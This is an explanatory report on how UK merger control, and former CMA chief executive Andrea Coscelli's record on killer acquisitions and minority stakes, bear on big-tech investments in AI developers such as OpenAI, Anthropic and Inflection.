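# Andrea Coscelli on big-tech partnerships and investments in AI labs

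## Who Andrea Coscelli is, and when an investment counts as a merger

Andrea Coscelli is an economist who ran the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK body that reviews mergers and enforces competition law, from July 2016 to July 2022. Since January 2023 he has worked at Keystone, a consultancy that advises technology companies and governments. He left the CMA four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before the large technology companies made their biggest investments in AI developers.

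Those investments are hard to classify. Microsoft put money into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each took a stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but none of the three bought the company it was funding. In an AI partnership like these, a large technology company gives an AI developer money or computing power in return for equity, revenue or access to the developer's models. In 2024 Microsoft also hired the core team of the start-up Inflection and licensed its technology without buying the company, which lawyers call an acqui-hire. Are deals like these mergers in substance, and how should merger control treat them? Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) says that two-thirds of the money AI start-ups raised in 2023 came from Big Tech. It adds that competition authorities have examined the partnerships mainly as possible mergers, though it is doubtful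 whether the investors ever sought control.

Coscelli ran the CMA when it reviewed Amazon's stake in Deliveroo and Facebook's purchase of Giphy. He has since spoken on a podcast (2025) and co-written an article on generative AI in merger review (2026). No statement by him on the OpenAI, Anthropic or Inflection deals has come to light. He may have made one, since conference remarks often go unpublished and consultants give much of their advice in private. For now, any view of his on those deals is an inference from what he did and said about other ones.

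He studied at Bocconi University in Milan and earned a doctorate in economics at Stanford. He was then a partner at Charles River Associates, an economics consultancy, and director of competition economics at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. In November 2013 he joined the CMA as executive director for markets and mergers, running the directorate responsible for UK merger control, and in July 2016 he became chief executive. He joined Keystone as co-head of its European practice, alongside the economist Cristina Caffarra. His 2026 speaker biography at Global Competition Review, a trade publication, lists him as Senior Partner and Head of Europe, advising companies and government bodies on merger reviews, antitrust, litigation and regulation.

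When Keystone announced the appointment, its co-founder Greg Richards said that the firm's clients over two decades had included "the largest technology companies". The firm also works for government agencies and law firms. According to its own profile at Global Competition Review, it has more than 30 economists and technologists in its London office, and its fields include generative AI, search, advertising technology and mobile ecosystems. Some of Keystone's clients may well have a direct interest in whether an AI partnership counts as a merger. So it matters whether Coscelli made a given statement as an official or as an adviser, although his job is not evidence that a client influenced anything he has said.

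### Influence and control

A company can fall under UK merger control without anyone buying it. The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if it meets the legal test for a "relevant merger situation", which *Mergers* (2025), the agency's guidance on jurisdiction and procedure, explains. Two or more enterprises must cease to be distinct, meaning they come under common ownership or control. The deal must also meet one of several size thresholds. Finally, it must either not have happened yet or have happened no more than four months before the CMA refers it for an in-depth inquiry. If the parties kept the deal quiet, the four months run from the day it became public.

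"Enterprise" is a loose term for the activities of a business or part of one, and the CMA gives more weight to the substance of an arrangement than to its legal form. Intellectual property alone is unlikely to be an enterprise unless recent or expected revenue can be traced to it. A group of employees with their know-how can be one if the buyer can carry on the business activity with them, so an acqui-hire can come within merger law. The CMA now cites its own Inflection decision as an example.

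The Enterprise Act 2002, which governed the CMA under Coscelli and still does, has three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, where the investor can influence the company's commercial policy without controlling it. The next is de facto control, where the investor decides that policy in practice without holding a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means more than half the votes. Reaching any of these levels is enough for two enterprises to cease to be distinct.

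Most of the difficulty is at the lowest level. Commercial policy includes the budget, the business plan, senior appointments and major investments. The CMA only has to show that the investor is able to influence this policy, not that it has ever done so or that it runs the company from day to day. An investor may get that ability from a shareholding large enough to block special resolutions (shareholder votes that need a 75% majority), from a right to appoint directors or board observers, or from contracts that make the company dependent on it. The CMA usually relies on a combination of these. The ordinary rights that protect a minority shareholder's money are unlikely to be enough.

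An AI developer's contracts with an investor may matter more than the investor's shares. *CMA follows through on 4Ps promises with proposed amendments to mergers guidance*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes on the draft of the current guidance, highlights two examples: a company that depends financially on an investor who regularly engages with its senior management, and a company that must buy a large part of an important input from its investor. A developer that trains its models on its investor's computers could fit either description. But under the final guidance, which follows a 2013 tribunal judgment, dependence counts only if it gives the investor a way to influence strategic decisions.

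A move from one level up to the next counts as a new merger, even though the two companies had already ceased to be distinct at the lower level. If only the first step counted, an investor could take a modest stake, wait four months and then take over the company without review. But an investor can gain a good deal of extra power *within* a level without creating a new merger. The CMA decided the Microsoft/OpenAI case on this point in March 2025. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported the CMA's finding that Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control.

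### The thresholds

Even when the CMA finds some level of control, it has jurisdiction only if the deal also meets one of the tests below. Parliament changed these tests from 1 January 2025, so the CMA applied the older ones under Coscelli.

| Test | Until the end of 2024 | Since 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million | The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million |
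| Share of supply | Together the parties supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, and the deal increases that share | The same, and at least one party has UK turnover above £10 million |
| Hybrid | No such test | One party supplies or buys at least 33% of some good or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million; another party has a UK connection |

According to *UK Government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the share of supply test gave the CMA jurisdiction in over three-quarters of phase 1 cases in the previous three years. The CMA has had great freedom in choosing which goods or services to count. But the deal has to increase the share, so the two parties must overlap somewhere. A large company that buys into a supplier, or into a company in a neighbouring market, may have no overlap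 with it.

The hybrid test fills that gap. In early 2025 Aurora Luoma, a competition partner at Skadden, linked it to killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a young firm to shut down a product that could have become a rival. Many such deals used to escape review because the target had hardly any UK sales. Under the hybrid test the target needs only a UK connection, and Luoma thought an attempt to compete in the UK, or some intellectual property rights there, might be enough. The government expected only two to five extra cases a year.

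For part of Coscelli's time, a deal could also qualify under special, lower thresholds if the target worked in certain sensitive fields, including artificial intelligence. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 removed those thresholds and moved the security questions into a separate regime.

The 2025 figures still apply, and the CMA repeated them in its December 2025 guidance. The changes now under discussion concern what the agency may count. In January 2026 the government proposed limiting the share of supply test to six measures, including value, quantity and the number of workers employed. It also proposed writing the grounds for material influence into statute. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* gives a shareholding of at least 15% and board representation as examples. There is currently no fixed minimum shareholding. Clifford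 Chance, another law firm, complained in response to the 2025 draft guidance that even a holding below 15% could sometimes give material influence, which it considered more interventionist than the rule in most other countries. Ministers announced a Competition Reform Bill in May 2026, but in late October the UK Government's consultation page, *Refining our competition regime*, still listed the responses as under analysis.

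### Harm to competition

The CMA considers whether the deal does any harm only after these steps. To block or change a merger, it must find a substantial lessening of competition. In phase 1, the first review, the CMA asks whether there is a realistic prospect of such harm. If there is, it must normally refer the deal to phase 2, an in-depth inquiry with a higher standard of proof, in which the harm must be more likely than not. The CMA may decline to refer the deal if the market is too small to justify the cost or if benefits to customers outweigh the harm, and the companies can avoid phase 2 by offering a remedy that the CMA accepts.

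In an invented example, Northgate, a cloud computing company, has UK turnover of £2 billion and supplies 40% of the UK market. In March 2025 it publicly buys 18% of Fennel, a start-up that trains language models and has UK sales of £3 million, and takes one of the six seats on Fennel's board.

Northgate's 18% stake could block a special resolution only if turnout fell below 72%, because 18 is a quarter of 72, and in a start-up the founders and the other investors generally vote. The CMA would therefore have to rely on the board seat and any other ties between the two companies to find that Northgate has material influence. If Fennel also has to buy most of its computing power from Northgate, such a finding looks plausible, though hardly certain.

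Fennel's £3 million turnover is far below the turnover threshold, and the deal doesn't increase any share of supply because the companies sell different things. The case would probably have ended there under the rules of Coscelli's time. But Northgate's 40% share of supply and £2 billion turnover are both high enough for the hybrid test, and Fennel's UK sales provide the required connection. The CMA could therefore review the purchase, even though it is only a minority stake in a very small company.

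Suppose next that Fennel had been planning a service to compete with Northgate's, and that officials think there is a 30% chance the stake will substantially lessen competition. (The CMA's staff are unlikely to put a number on it.) That could be enough to start phase 2, but it would be too low for an adverse finding at the end of it.

Suppose the CMA never opened a case, the four months ran out, and in 2027 Northgate gains a veto over Fennel's budget. Whether this is a new merger depends on what the veto does in practice, since the same contract wording could lead to either result. A veto lets Northgate block a budget but not write one, and material influence already includes influence over a budget. If Fennel's managers still set their own course and negotiate when Northgate objects, Northgate still has only material influence, the lowest level, and the CMA has nothing new to review. But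 if they have learned to propose only what Northgate wants, Northgate may in effect be deciding Fennel's policy. That would be de facto control and a new merger, with a new four-month period.

### Who decides

CMA officials take the phase 1 decision. At phase 2 the case passes to an Inquiry Group, a few people chosen for each case from a panel of independent experts whom the Secretary of State appoints. The group decides afresh whether there is a relevant merger situation, whether it harms competition, and what remedy to impose if it does. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) point out that the law prevents members of the CMA's board, who include the chief executive, from engaging in these decisions.

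The cases of 2016 to 2022 are therefore limited evidence of Coscelli's own views. Inquiry Groups cleared Amazon's stake in Deliveroo and ordered Facebook to sell Giphy, and Coscelli had no vote in either decision. He did lead the organisation whose staff chose which deals to investigate and which to refer. Those choices probably reflect his priorities to some degree, but his speeches and articles are better evidence of what he thinks.

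The Competition Reform Bill would give the CMA's board a role in phase 2. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*, sub-committees of board members and outside experts would replace the Inquiry Groups. The law firm reports worries that board members will lack the time for such detailed work, and that decisions may become, or at least look, more open to political influence.

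## 2016 to 2022: killer acquisitions and minority stakes at Coscelli's CMA

Competition authorities have traditionally worried most about mergers between companies that already compete. They usually saw a large company's purchase of a start-up in a neighbouring business as harmless or even useful, since the start-up gained money and customers. While Coscelli ran the CMA, economists developed two theories of how such a purchase could do harm, and his agency tested versions of both.

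### Buying a rival to shut it down

A killer acquisition makes sense only because of what the buyer already sells. Suppose a company will earn £100 million from the only drug for some disease, and a start-up is working on an alternative. Finishing it would cost £10 million, with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, the two companies will earn £35 million each, but a single owner of both drugs would earn £110 million.

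The start-up can expect to receive £17.5 million for the £10 million it spends, so it carries on. If the older company owned the project, a successful drug would add only £10 million to its income, or £5 million on average after allowing for failure, so it would stop the work. But while the start-up owns the project, the older company can expect to lose £32.5 million, so it will pay more than the project is worth to the start-up and then drop it.

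*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) models this behaviour and tests for it in the drug industry, tracking the development of more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years. It counts a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition in the same way. After purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show further development than projects whose buyers had no overlap, although the two groups had looked similar beforehand. The gap was concentrated where the buyer faced little competition and where its own patent had long to run.

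Several findings count against innocent explanations for why buyers stopped projects. The result also held for targets with a single drug, so it can't be explained only by buyers keeping the best of several projects. Development had not declined before the acquisitions, as it might have if the targets were already failing. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive, which suggests that buyers weren't after the staff. Overlapping deals also bunched just below the value at which companies had to notify the US authorities.

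Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They do not conclude that these deals make society worse off overall, because the hope of selling to a large company may lead people to start more drug projects.

### Buying instead of building

Cristina Caffarra, Gregory Crawford and Tommaso Valletti argued in a 2020 essay on VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, that a different kind of harm, the reverse killer acquisition, is more common in technology. In this kind of deal, the buyer drops its own project. For example, a platform that wants to offer payments to small shops can build the service or buy a company that has one. If it buys, it may shelve its own project. The company it bought may do very well, but the shops get one service where they might have had two.

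Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti dispute the usual defence of these deals, that building the same thing twice wastes money. They argue that companies innovate harder when somebody may overtake them, and that consumers gain from having a choice of products. It is hard to prove that a buyer would have built the service itself, because the buyer will always deny it. The best evidence is often in the buyer's internal documents, where managers compare the cost of buying with the cost of building. Authorities cannot fight every case on such evidence, so the three economists wanted the most dominant companies to have to show that a deal would benefit consumers.

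They illustrated the theory with three cases that the CMA took to phase 2 under Coscelli, including Amazon's stake in Deliveroo. Foschi's *CMA clears Amazon's minority investment in Deliveroo* lists Caffarra in the Charles River Associates team that advised Amazon on that case. The essay disclosed the firm's role.

### The CMA looks back

In June 2019 the CMA published a study of past digital mergers that it had commissioned from Lear, an Italian economic consultancy. The study, *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019), found that between 2008 and 2018 Google bought 168 companies, Facebook 71 and Amazon 60. Most of the targets sold something that complemented the buyer's products. Nearly 60% were four years old or younger when they were bought, and it is very hard to tell whether a company that young will become a serious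 competitor.

The team then reviewed five past deals: Facebook/Instagram, Google/Waze, Priceline/Kayak, Expedia/Trivago and Amazon/The Book Depository. The CMA's predecessors had cleared four of them and never examined Expedia/Trivago, which met neither the turnover test nor the share of supply test.

Facebook's purchase of Instagram is the best-known case. In 2012 the Office of Fair Trading regarded Instagram as a photo app with limited appeal to advertisers, and not particularly well placed to challenge Facebook in the short run. Argentesi and colleagues thought officials might have underestimated its potential, but mainly criticised them for not analysing what advertisers look for in a platform. Between 2015 and 2018 Facebook's share of the time UK users spent on social networks fell from 86% to 58%, while Instagram's rose from 4% to 11%, so owning Instagram helped Facebook reach people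 it was losing.

Even so, the team could not say whether the clearance had left consumers worse off. Facebook's infrastructure and advertising expertise had helped Instagram grow, and nobody knows how Instagram would have developed alone. A commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *CMA invites views on digital mergers while French shelve plans*, described the result as gaps in past analyses but no clear competitive harm. The study is therefore stronger evidence that officials asked too few questions than that they made the wrong decisions. The team advised authorities to look closely at unusually high purchase prices, to consider more than the customary two years ahead, and to accept more uncertainty about what would have happened without the deal.

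Coscelli presented the study in a speech in Paris and invited comments on the CMA's merger guidelines. In an article on the same theme, he noted that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had made over 400 acquisitions in a decade. Authorities had examined only a handful and blocked none, which led him to ask "whether we as competition authorities have got the balance right".

The figure of 400 doesn't measure how many of the deals did harm. Nobody has established that the rate of killer acquisitions among drug companies holds for technology companies. If it did, between 21 and 30 of the 400 deals would have been killer acquisitions, a small but not negligible share.

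Coscelli (2020) explained his reasoning more fully in *Speech at GCR Live*. Many digital markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so firms compete to win the whole market. A leader that buys its challenger avoids the next contest, so wrongly clearing the deal can do consumers great harm. Coscelli rejected as bad economics some people's view that authorities should stay out when the future is unclear. He said the legal test is whether harm is more likely than not, and that it "remains applicable however uncertain the future is".

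But Coscelli did not treat every expensive purchase as suspicious. PayPal paid far more for the payments company iZettle than the valuation proposed for iZettle's stock market flotation, and he said the CMA had concluded that commercial reasons justified the price.

The CMA published its revised merger assessment guidelines in March 2021. They distinguish between future competition, which begins once a new company has entered a market, and dynamic competition, which is the effort companies already make because others might enter or expand. A merger can weaken this effort even if the entry would never have succeeded. Robb's *Developing thinking in merger assessment* links the revision to concern about those 400 deals, and to research suggesting that authorities had been too ready to believe that promised efficiencies and new entrants would offset the harm from mergers.

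A month later the CMA issued a joint statement with the Australian and German authorities. The CMA, ACCC and Bundeskartellamt's *Joint statement on merger control enforcement* (2021) warned that buying a small start-up could mean buying a major future threat, and said that uncertainty should not lead to clearance by default. In the announcement by the Bundeskartellamt (2021), Coscelli said he had heard from UK companies in great difficulty after authorities cleared problematic deals, "some unable to survive because they can no longer compete".

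### Amazon's 16% of Deliveroo

In May 2019 Amazon agreed to invest in Deliveroo, the restaurant delivery company, in return for a 16% stake and board representation. Amazon led a $575 million funding round, according to Reuters' *UK clears Amazon deal to buy 16% stake in online food platform* (2020). CMA staff interviewed Amazon's senior management, which Coscelli cited in his 2020 speech as an example of the agency's wider search for evidence. The CMA referred the deal to phase 2 in December 2019.

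Deliveroo's UK turnover was above the £70 million threshold, so jurisdiction depended on whether Amazon would gain material influence. The Inquiry Group found in the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Amazon of a minority shareholding and certain rights* (2020) that it would, based on the investment and its rights together with how Deliveroo's managers and other shareholders saw Amazon. They regarded it as a strategic investor with relevant expertise, a current and future business partner, and a possible buyer of the whole company, so they were likely to give its views real weight.

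The main concern was Amazon itself. It had run its own restaurant delivery service in the UK from 2016 to 2018, and began examining a deal with Deliveroo only months after closing that service. Internal documents showed that Amazon was still interested in restaurant delivery, partly as a benefit for Prime subscribers. The group concluded that without the deal Amazon would probably return to the market within five years. It did not require a dated plan, or proof of whether Amazon would build a service, buy one or find a partner.

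The group concluded that a 16% stake in Deliveroo would leave most of Amazon's incentive to re-enter the market and compete intact, because Amazon would bear only a small share of any profit Deliveroo lost. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose Deliveroo makes £2 on an order. If Amazon wins the customer and makes the same £2, its share of Deliveroo's profit falls by 32p, so it is still £1.68 better off. If Amazon owned all of Deliveroo, it would gain nothing. Some evidence suggested that Amazon saw Deliveroo as its way back into the market, but the group did not think this made a loss of competition likely enough.

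Amazon might also have pressed Deliveroo to compete less. The incentive would have been stronger here, because Amazon would keep all the profit from any customers who switched to it. But with only material influence, Amazon could not have imposed a policy that Deliveroo's managers and other shareholders opposed, and Uber Eats and Just Eat could have taken customers from a weaker Deliveroo. The group reached a similar conclusion on fast grocery delivery and cleared the deal in August 2020. It added that a materially larger stake could change the assessment.

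### Facebook's purchase of Giphy

Facebook completed its purchase of all of Giphy, the leading supplier of the short looping animations that people add to messages, in May 2020. In June, the CMA ordered Facebook to run the two businesses separately during the inquiry, and it later fined the company £50.5 million for breaching that order.

In November 2021 the Inquiry Group found harm in two markets. In social media, Facebook could control its competitors' access to Giphy's animations. The finding on display advertising was more unusual. Wilson Sonsini's *CMA Orders Meta to Divest GIPHY*, a law firm's account, explains that Giphy had launched advertising services in the United States and was considering expanding to other countries, including the UK. Facebook, which already had nearly half of the £7 billion UK display advertising market, ended those services when it took over Giphy. The CMA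 (2021) said that the deal had removed a potential challenger and ordered Facebook, by then called Meta, to sell Giphy.

Facebook's purchase of Giphy looks like a killer acquisition because Giphy's advertising business was closed, but Facebook kept the animations going. The CMA's inquiry group did not have to prove that Facebook bought Giphy in order to shut any of it down. It only had to find that the loss of a possible competitor had substantially weakened competition.

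Meta appealed, and in July 2022, the month Coscelli left, the Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld the decision on five of the six grounds. The CMA (2022) reported that the tribunal had "no hesitation" in finding the conclusion on dynamic competition lawful. Meta won only on a procedural point about other companies' confidential information. In October 2022, after reconsidering the case, the CMA again ordered the sale.

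### The objection from start-ups

Many founders and their investors expect to make their money by selling to a larger company. If authorities make such sales harder, investors may put less money into start-ups, and some products will never be developed. Meta made this argument during the Giphy inquiry, accusing the CMA of "sending a chilling message to start-up entrepreneurs", according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook owner Meta ordered to sell Giphy by UK watchdog*. Meta had its own reasons for saying so, but the economic argument is respectable. Because of this effect, Cunningham and colleagues left open how much harm killer acquisitions do overall.

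In 2020 Coadec, a lobby group for UK start-ups, complained about the CMA's investigations as well as its prohibitions. It told the Chancellor that these interventions "starve scaling companies of capital at the very moment they need it most", Hellard reported in *Competition regulator "killing" UK startups with last-minute interventions*.

Deliveroo's experience partly supports this complaint. Almost 15 months passed between Amazon's agreement and the final clearance. In March 2020, with the pandemic closing restaurants, Deliveroo warned the CMA that without new funds it would soon have to start insolvency proceedings. The Inquiry Group provisionally cleared the deal in April because it thought Deliveroo would otherwise fail. Orders then recovered, so the group dropped that reasoning and assessed the deal's effect on competition instead.

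The CMA answered Coadec by pointing to a speech by its chair, Andrew Tyrie, who said there had probably been too little merger enforcement in digital markets. Coscelli gave his own answer to the general argument in *Ahead of the curve*, an Australian lecture in February 2021. He accepted that intervention could deter investment and said the CMA tried to guard against this, but he weighed that risk against the risk of doing nothing in markets that can tip quickly towards monopoly and are unlikely to correct themselves. He also defended the CMA's proposal for a lower standard of proof when the most powerful platforms buy companies. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Speech to techUK panel on digital competition* pointed out that under this reform a "greater than fanciful" chance of harm would be enough to block a deal.

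In his answer, Coscelli explains why wrongly clearing a merger is harmful, but he doesn't estimate how much investment would be lost under a stricter policy. Later evidence is hard to interpret. Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, cites research attributing a sharp fall in purchases of smaller start-ups between 2021 and 2024 to strict US merger review, but interest rates also rose steeply in those years, which would have depressed such deals anyway.

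In a podcast interview as he left office, reported in City AM's *Outgoing CMA chief still has 'anxiety' about the path of competition regulator* (2022), Coscelli still praised the CMA's approach to merger control and criticised only the slowness of its antitrust cases. He added that agencies should "be open about previous mistakes".

### From Deliveroo and Giphy to the AI labs

Applying any of this to the AI partnerships requires inference, partly from decisions in which Coscelli had no vote. The Deliveroo case suggests that a stake well below 25% can bring a partnership within merger control when the investor also has a board seat and close commercial ties, such as supplying computing power.

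Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have the means to develop language models, so a assessment of future rivalry should consider whether funding another company's lab makes them invest less in their own. Coscelli would probably not accept that AI's future is too uncertain to ask this. The answer may still favour the investor, because on the Deliveroo reasoning a company with a small share of a lab's profits keeps most of its incentive to compete with that lab. That incentive could be weaker if the partnership also lets the investor sell the lab's models, since it would then have less need for its own.

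The killer-acquisition theory fits these deals badly. It requires a buyer who stops the work, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were growing on their investors' money. The drug study also offers little guidance on hiring deals such as Microsoft's with Inflection. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2020) state in their slides on *Killer Acquisitions* that "Killer acquisitions are not acquihires", because most of the inventors left. Microsoft wanted Inflection's people and got them, so it makes more sense to ask whether Microsoft would otherwise have built such a team itself, and whether what remained of Inflection could still compete.

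## 2023 to 2025: how the AI deals were judged after Coscelli left the CMA

The CMA has decided five cases on AI deals, all under Coscelli's successor, Sarah Cardell. Cardell says in the CMA's *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI* (2024) that her term began just before the agency's new strategy of early 2023. All five cases ended at phase 1, so officials decided them without an Inquiry Group.

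The nearest thing to a known comment by Coscelli on these deals is *Generative AI and Competitive Disruption*, an April 2026 article he wrote with Chissell and colleagues. It is about AI in industries such as banking and manufacturing. They leave out technology companies' own investments in AI because others have covered them widely.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and a further undisclosed sum in October 2024. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), these investments made Microsoft the largest investor but gave it few formal powers. It had no seat on the board, and its veto rights covered little beyond the usual protections for an investor's money. Microsoft got much more from its contracts, which gave it an exclusive licence to most of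 OpenAI's technology and, for years, required OpenAI to get all its computing power from Microsoft.

On 8 December 2023 the CMA started looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it thought Microsoft might have moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. The case began when the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, and Microsoft offered to employ them. By the evening of 21 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back and replace most of the board.

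Only a move of that kind could still give the CMA jurisdiction, because Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, and the time limit for reviewing that step had long passed. The CMA's mergers intelligence staff, who look for deals that companies haven't notified, did not think in 2019 that the investment merited an investigation. AI was at a much earlier stage then, and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK.

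Coscelli was chief executive at the time, so this one of the five deals does bear on his record. There is no evidence that he took part in the choice, and it would be unfair to give the deal much weight, because a company without UK sales could not have met the turnover test and officials would have struggled to find an overlap with Microsoft.

When Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on its $10 billion investment in February 2023, the agency declined to investigate because Microsoft probably already had material influence and the new agreements had not changed that.

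OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it instead described levers that Microsoft had over five critical inputs, and gave examples of their use. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its supply of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also found that in early 2023 OpenAI had approached Microsoft about working with a developer whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the CMA has not published the reason.

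Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI made a deal with Apple, launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses that Microsoft said was aimed at Microsoft's customers, and raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank. Even in the Altman affair, the CMA regarded Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition for him, and Microsoft did not have the decisive say over the new board.

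Microsoft's deal with OpenAI kept changing while officials studied it. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. In January 2025 it exchanged most of its exclusive right to supply computing power for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It also let OpenAI build capacity with other companies, which made possible the $100 billion Stargate project with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX.

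Six weeks later, on 5 March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing power. According to the CMA's timetable, the formal inquiry had opened only the day before, after almost 15 months of preliminary work.

The CMA judged the partnership as it stood when it made its decision, so it left open whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI earlier, for example in late 2023. It also stressed that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. There is no public evidence that Microsoft loosened the terms to escape review, and OpenAI's need for more computing power may be enough to explain the change.

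### Anthropic and Mistral

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* lists the terms. Amazon could convert its investment into non-voting shares in certain circumstances. It became Anthropic's main cloud provider for some workloads, and it could use Anthropic's models in its own services and offer them to its cloud customers. Anthropic also had to consult Amazon on significant business issues and tell it first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

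The CMA considered whether these terms together gave Amazon material influence, but did not decide, because the deal met neither size test. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and on the available evidence the two companies did not jointly supply 25% of any product or service in the UK. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, had argued that the two overlapped only in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other AI products. The CMA had counted over 300 competitors in foundation models.

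So the September 2024 Amazon decision is not evidence that Anthropic was free of Amazon's influence. The same deal might well meet the hybrid test, which came into force three months later, because Amazon is one of the UK's largest cloud providers.

In Google's case the CMA did decide the question of influence. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google held non-voting shares and debt convertible into more such shares. Google had no board seat, and its agreements to supply computing power and distribute Anthropic's models were not exclusive. Like Amazon, it had a right to consult with Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right could in principle bring influence, but noted that other investors had the same or similar rights. After reading a large volume of internal documents, the CMA found no material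 influence.

Google's consultation right was in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights in that letter only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal. Anyone who judges a partnership by its press releases may therefore miss some of its most important terms.

Microsoft's stake in Mistral, a French developer, was far smaller, at €15 million, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Microsoft-Mistral AI Partnership* (2024). Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* adds that the CMA thought the companies' other agreements were too minor to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft.

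### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring, and extended Inflection's credit. The CMA left the sums out of its published decision, but the headline of The Information's *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* gives the total. GZERO's *An inflection point for Microsoft* reports that Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, and calls the deal "as close to an acquisition as you can get" without buying a company.

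The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) uses a test from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment to distinguish ordinary hiring from a merger. If a company gets no more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the open market, it has acquired "bare assets". It may have acquired an enterprise if it gets something extra because those assets had already been working together as a business.

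The CMA thought Microsoft had also obtained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which it could put to work on its own products at once. AI technology goes out of date quickly unless people keep developing it, so the team is the core of a business that makes chatbots. The CMA also found that the team continued Inflection's consumer work inside Microsoft. It said the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence.

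Microsoft objected that each employee had made an individual choice and that no job offer depended on anyone else accepting. The CMA replied that all the offers depended on the waiver agreement, and that in economic reality a core team had transferred. Microsoft also pointed out that Inflection still owned its technology and its chatbot, Pi. This objection is stronger, since Inflection was still in business and could license its models to others. But part of a business can be an enterprise, so the CMA didn't have to show that Microsoft had taken all of Inflection's business. Inflection also needed help from its former employees during a transition period.

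The deal still had to meet a size test. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used the share of supply test, counting visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It treated ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. This gave Microsoft and Inflection a combined share of 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed no more than 5%, but any increase is enough under this test.

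A small increase matters much more when officials assess harm. Pi had failed to build or keep a large audience, and competitors could easily copy the emotional intelligence meant to set it apart. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers saw a feature that made its models more attractive than those of established suppliers. The CMA therefore found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition and cleared the deal in September 2024.

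The officials looked at what consumers and businesses would lose if Inflection stopped competing with Microsoft. Their two theories of harm did not include a reverse killer acquisition, in which Microsoft would have built a similar team itself without the deal. Microsoft told them that it did not want a second chatbot or Pi's users because it had already built Copilot. That makes it more likely that Microsoft paid the $650 million to get Inflection's people than to remove a rival.

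### The European Union and the United States

The European Commission can review a deal as a merger only if somebody acquires control, meaning decisive influence on a lasting basis. Material influence, the UK's test, is not enough. In April 2024, people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024) that the Commission would not formally investigate Microsoft and OpenAI, because the deal fell short of a takeover and Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the Commission must find "a change of control on a lasting basis" before it can examine any harm.

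The campaign group ARTICLE 19 had argued the opposite in its *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, which described the Altman affair as strong evidence of decisive influence and said companies should not be able to hide such influence behind the word "partnership". But the CMA, which had access to many internal documents, later agreed with the Commission that Microsoft lacked control. The two authorities differed mainly in what their laws allow them to do about influence short of control.

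The Commission and the German authority both regarded Microsoft/Inflection as a merger, but Inflection's sales were below the EU thresholds. National authorities had been able to ask the Commission to take such cases until September 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they could not refer a deal they had no power to review themselves. The Dutch authority complained that the ruling had taken away its chance to assess the deal, and called for a new power, according to CPI's *ACM*.

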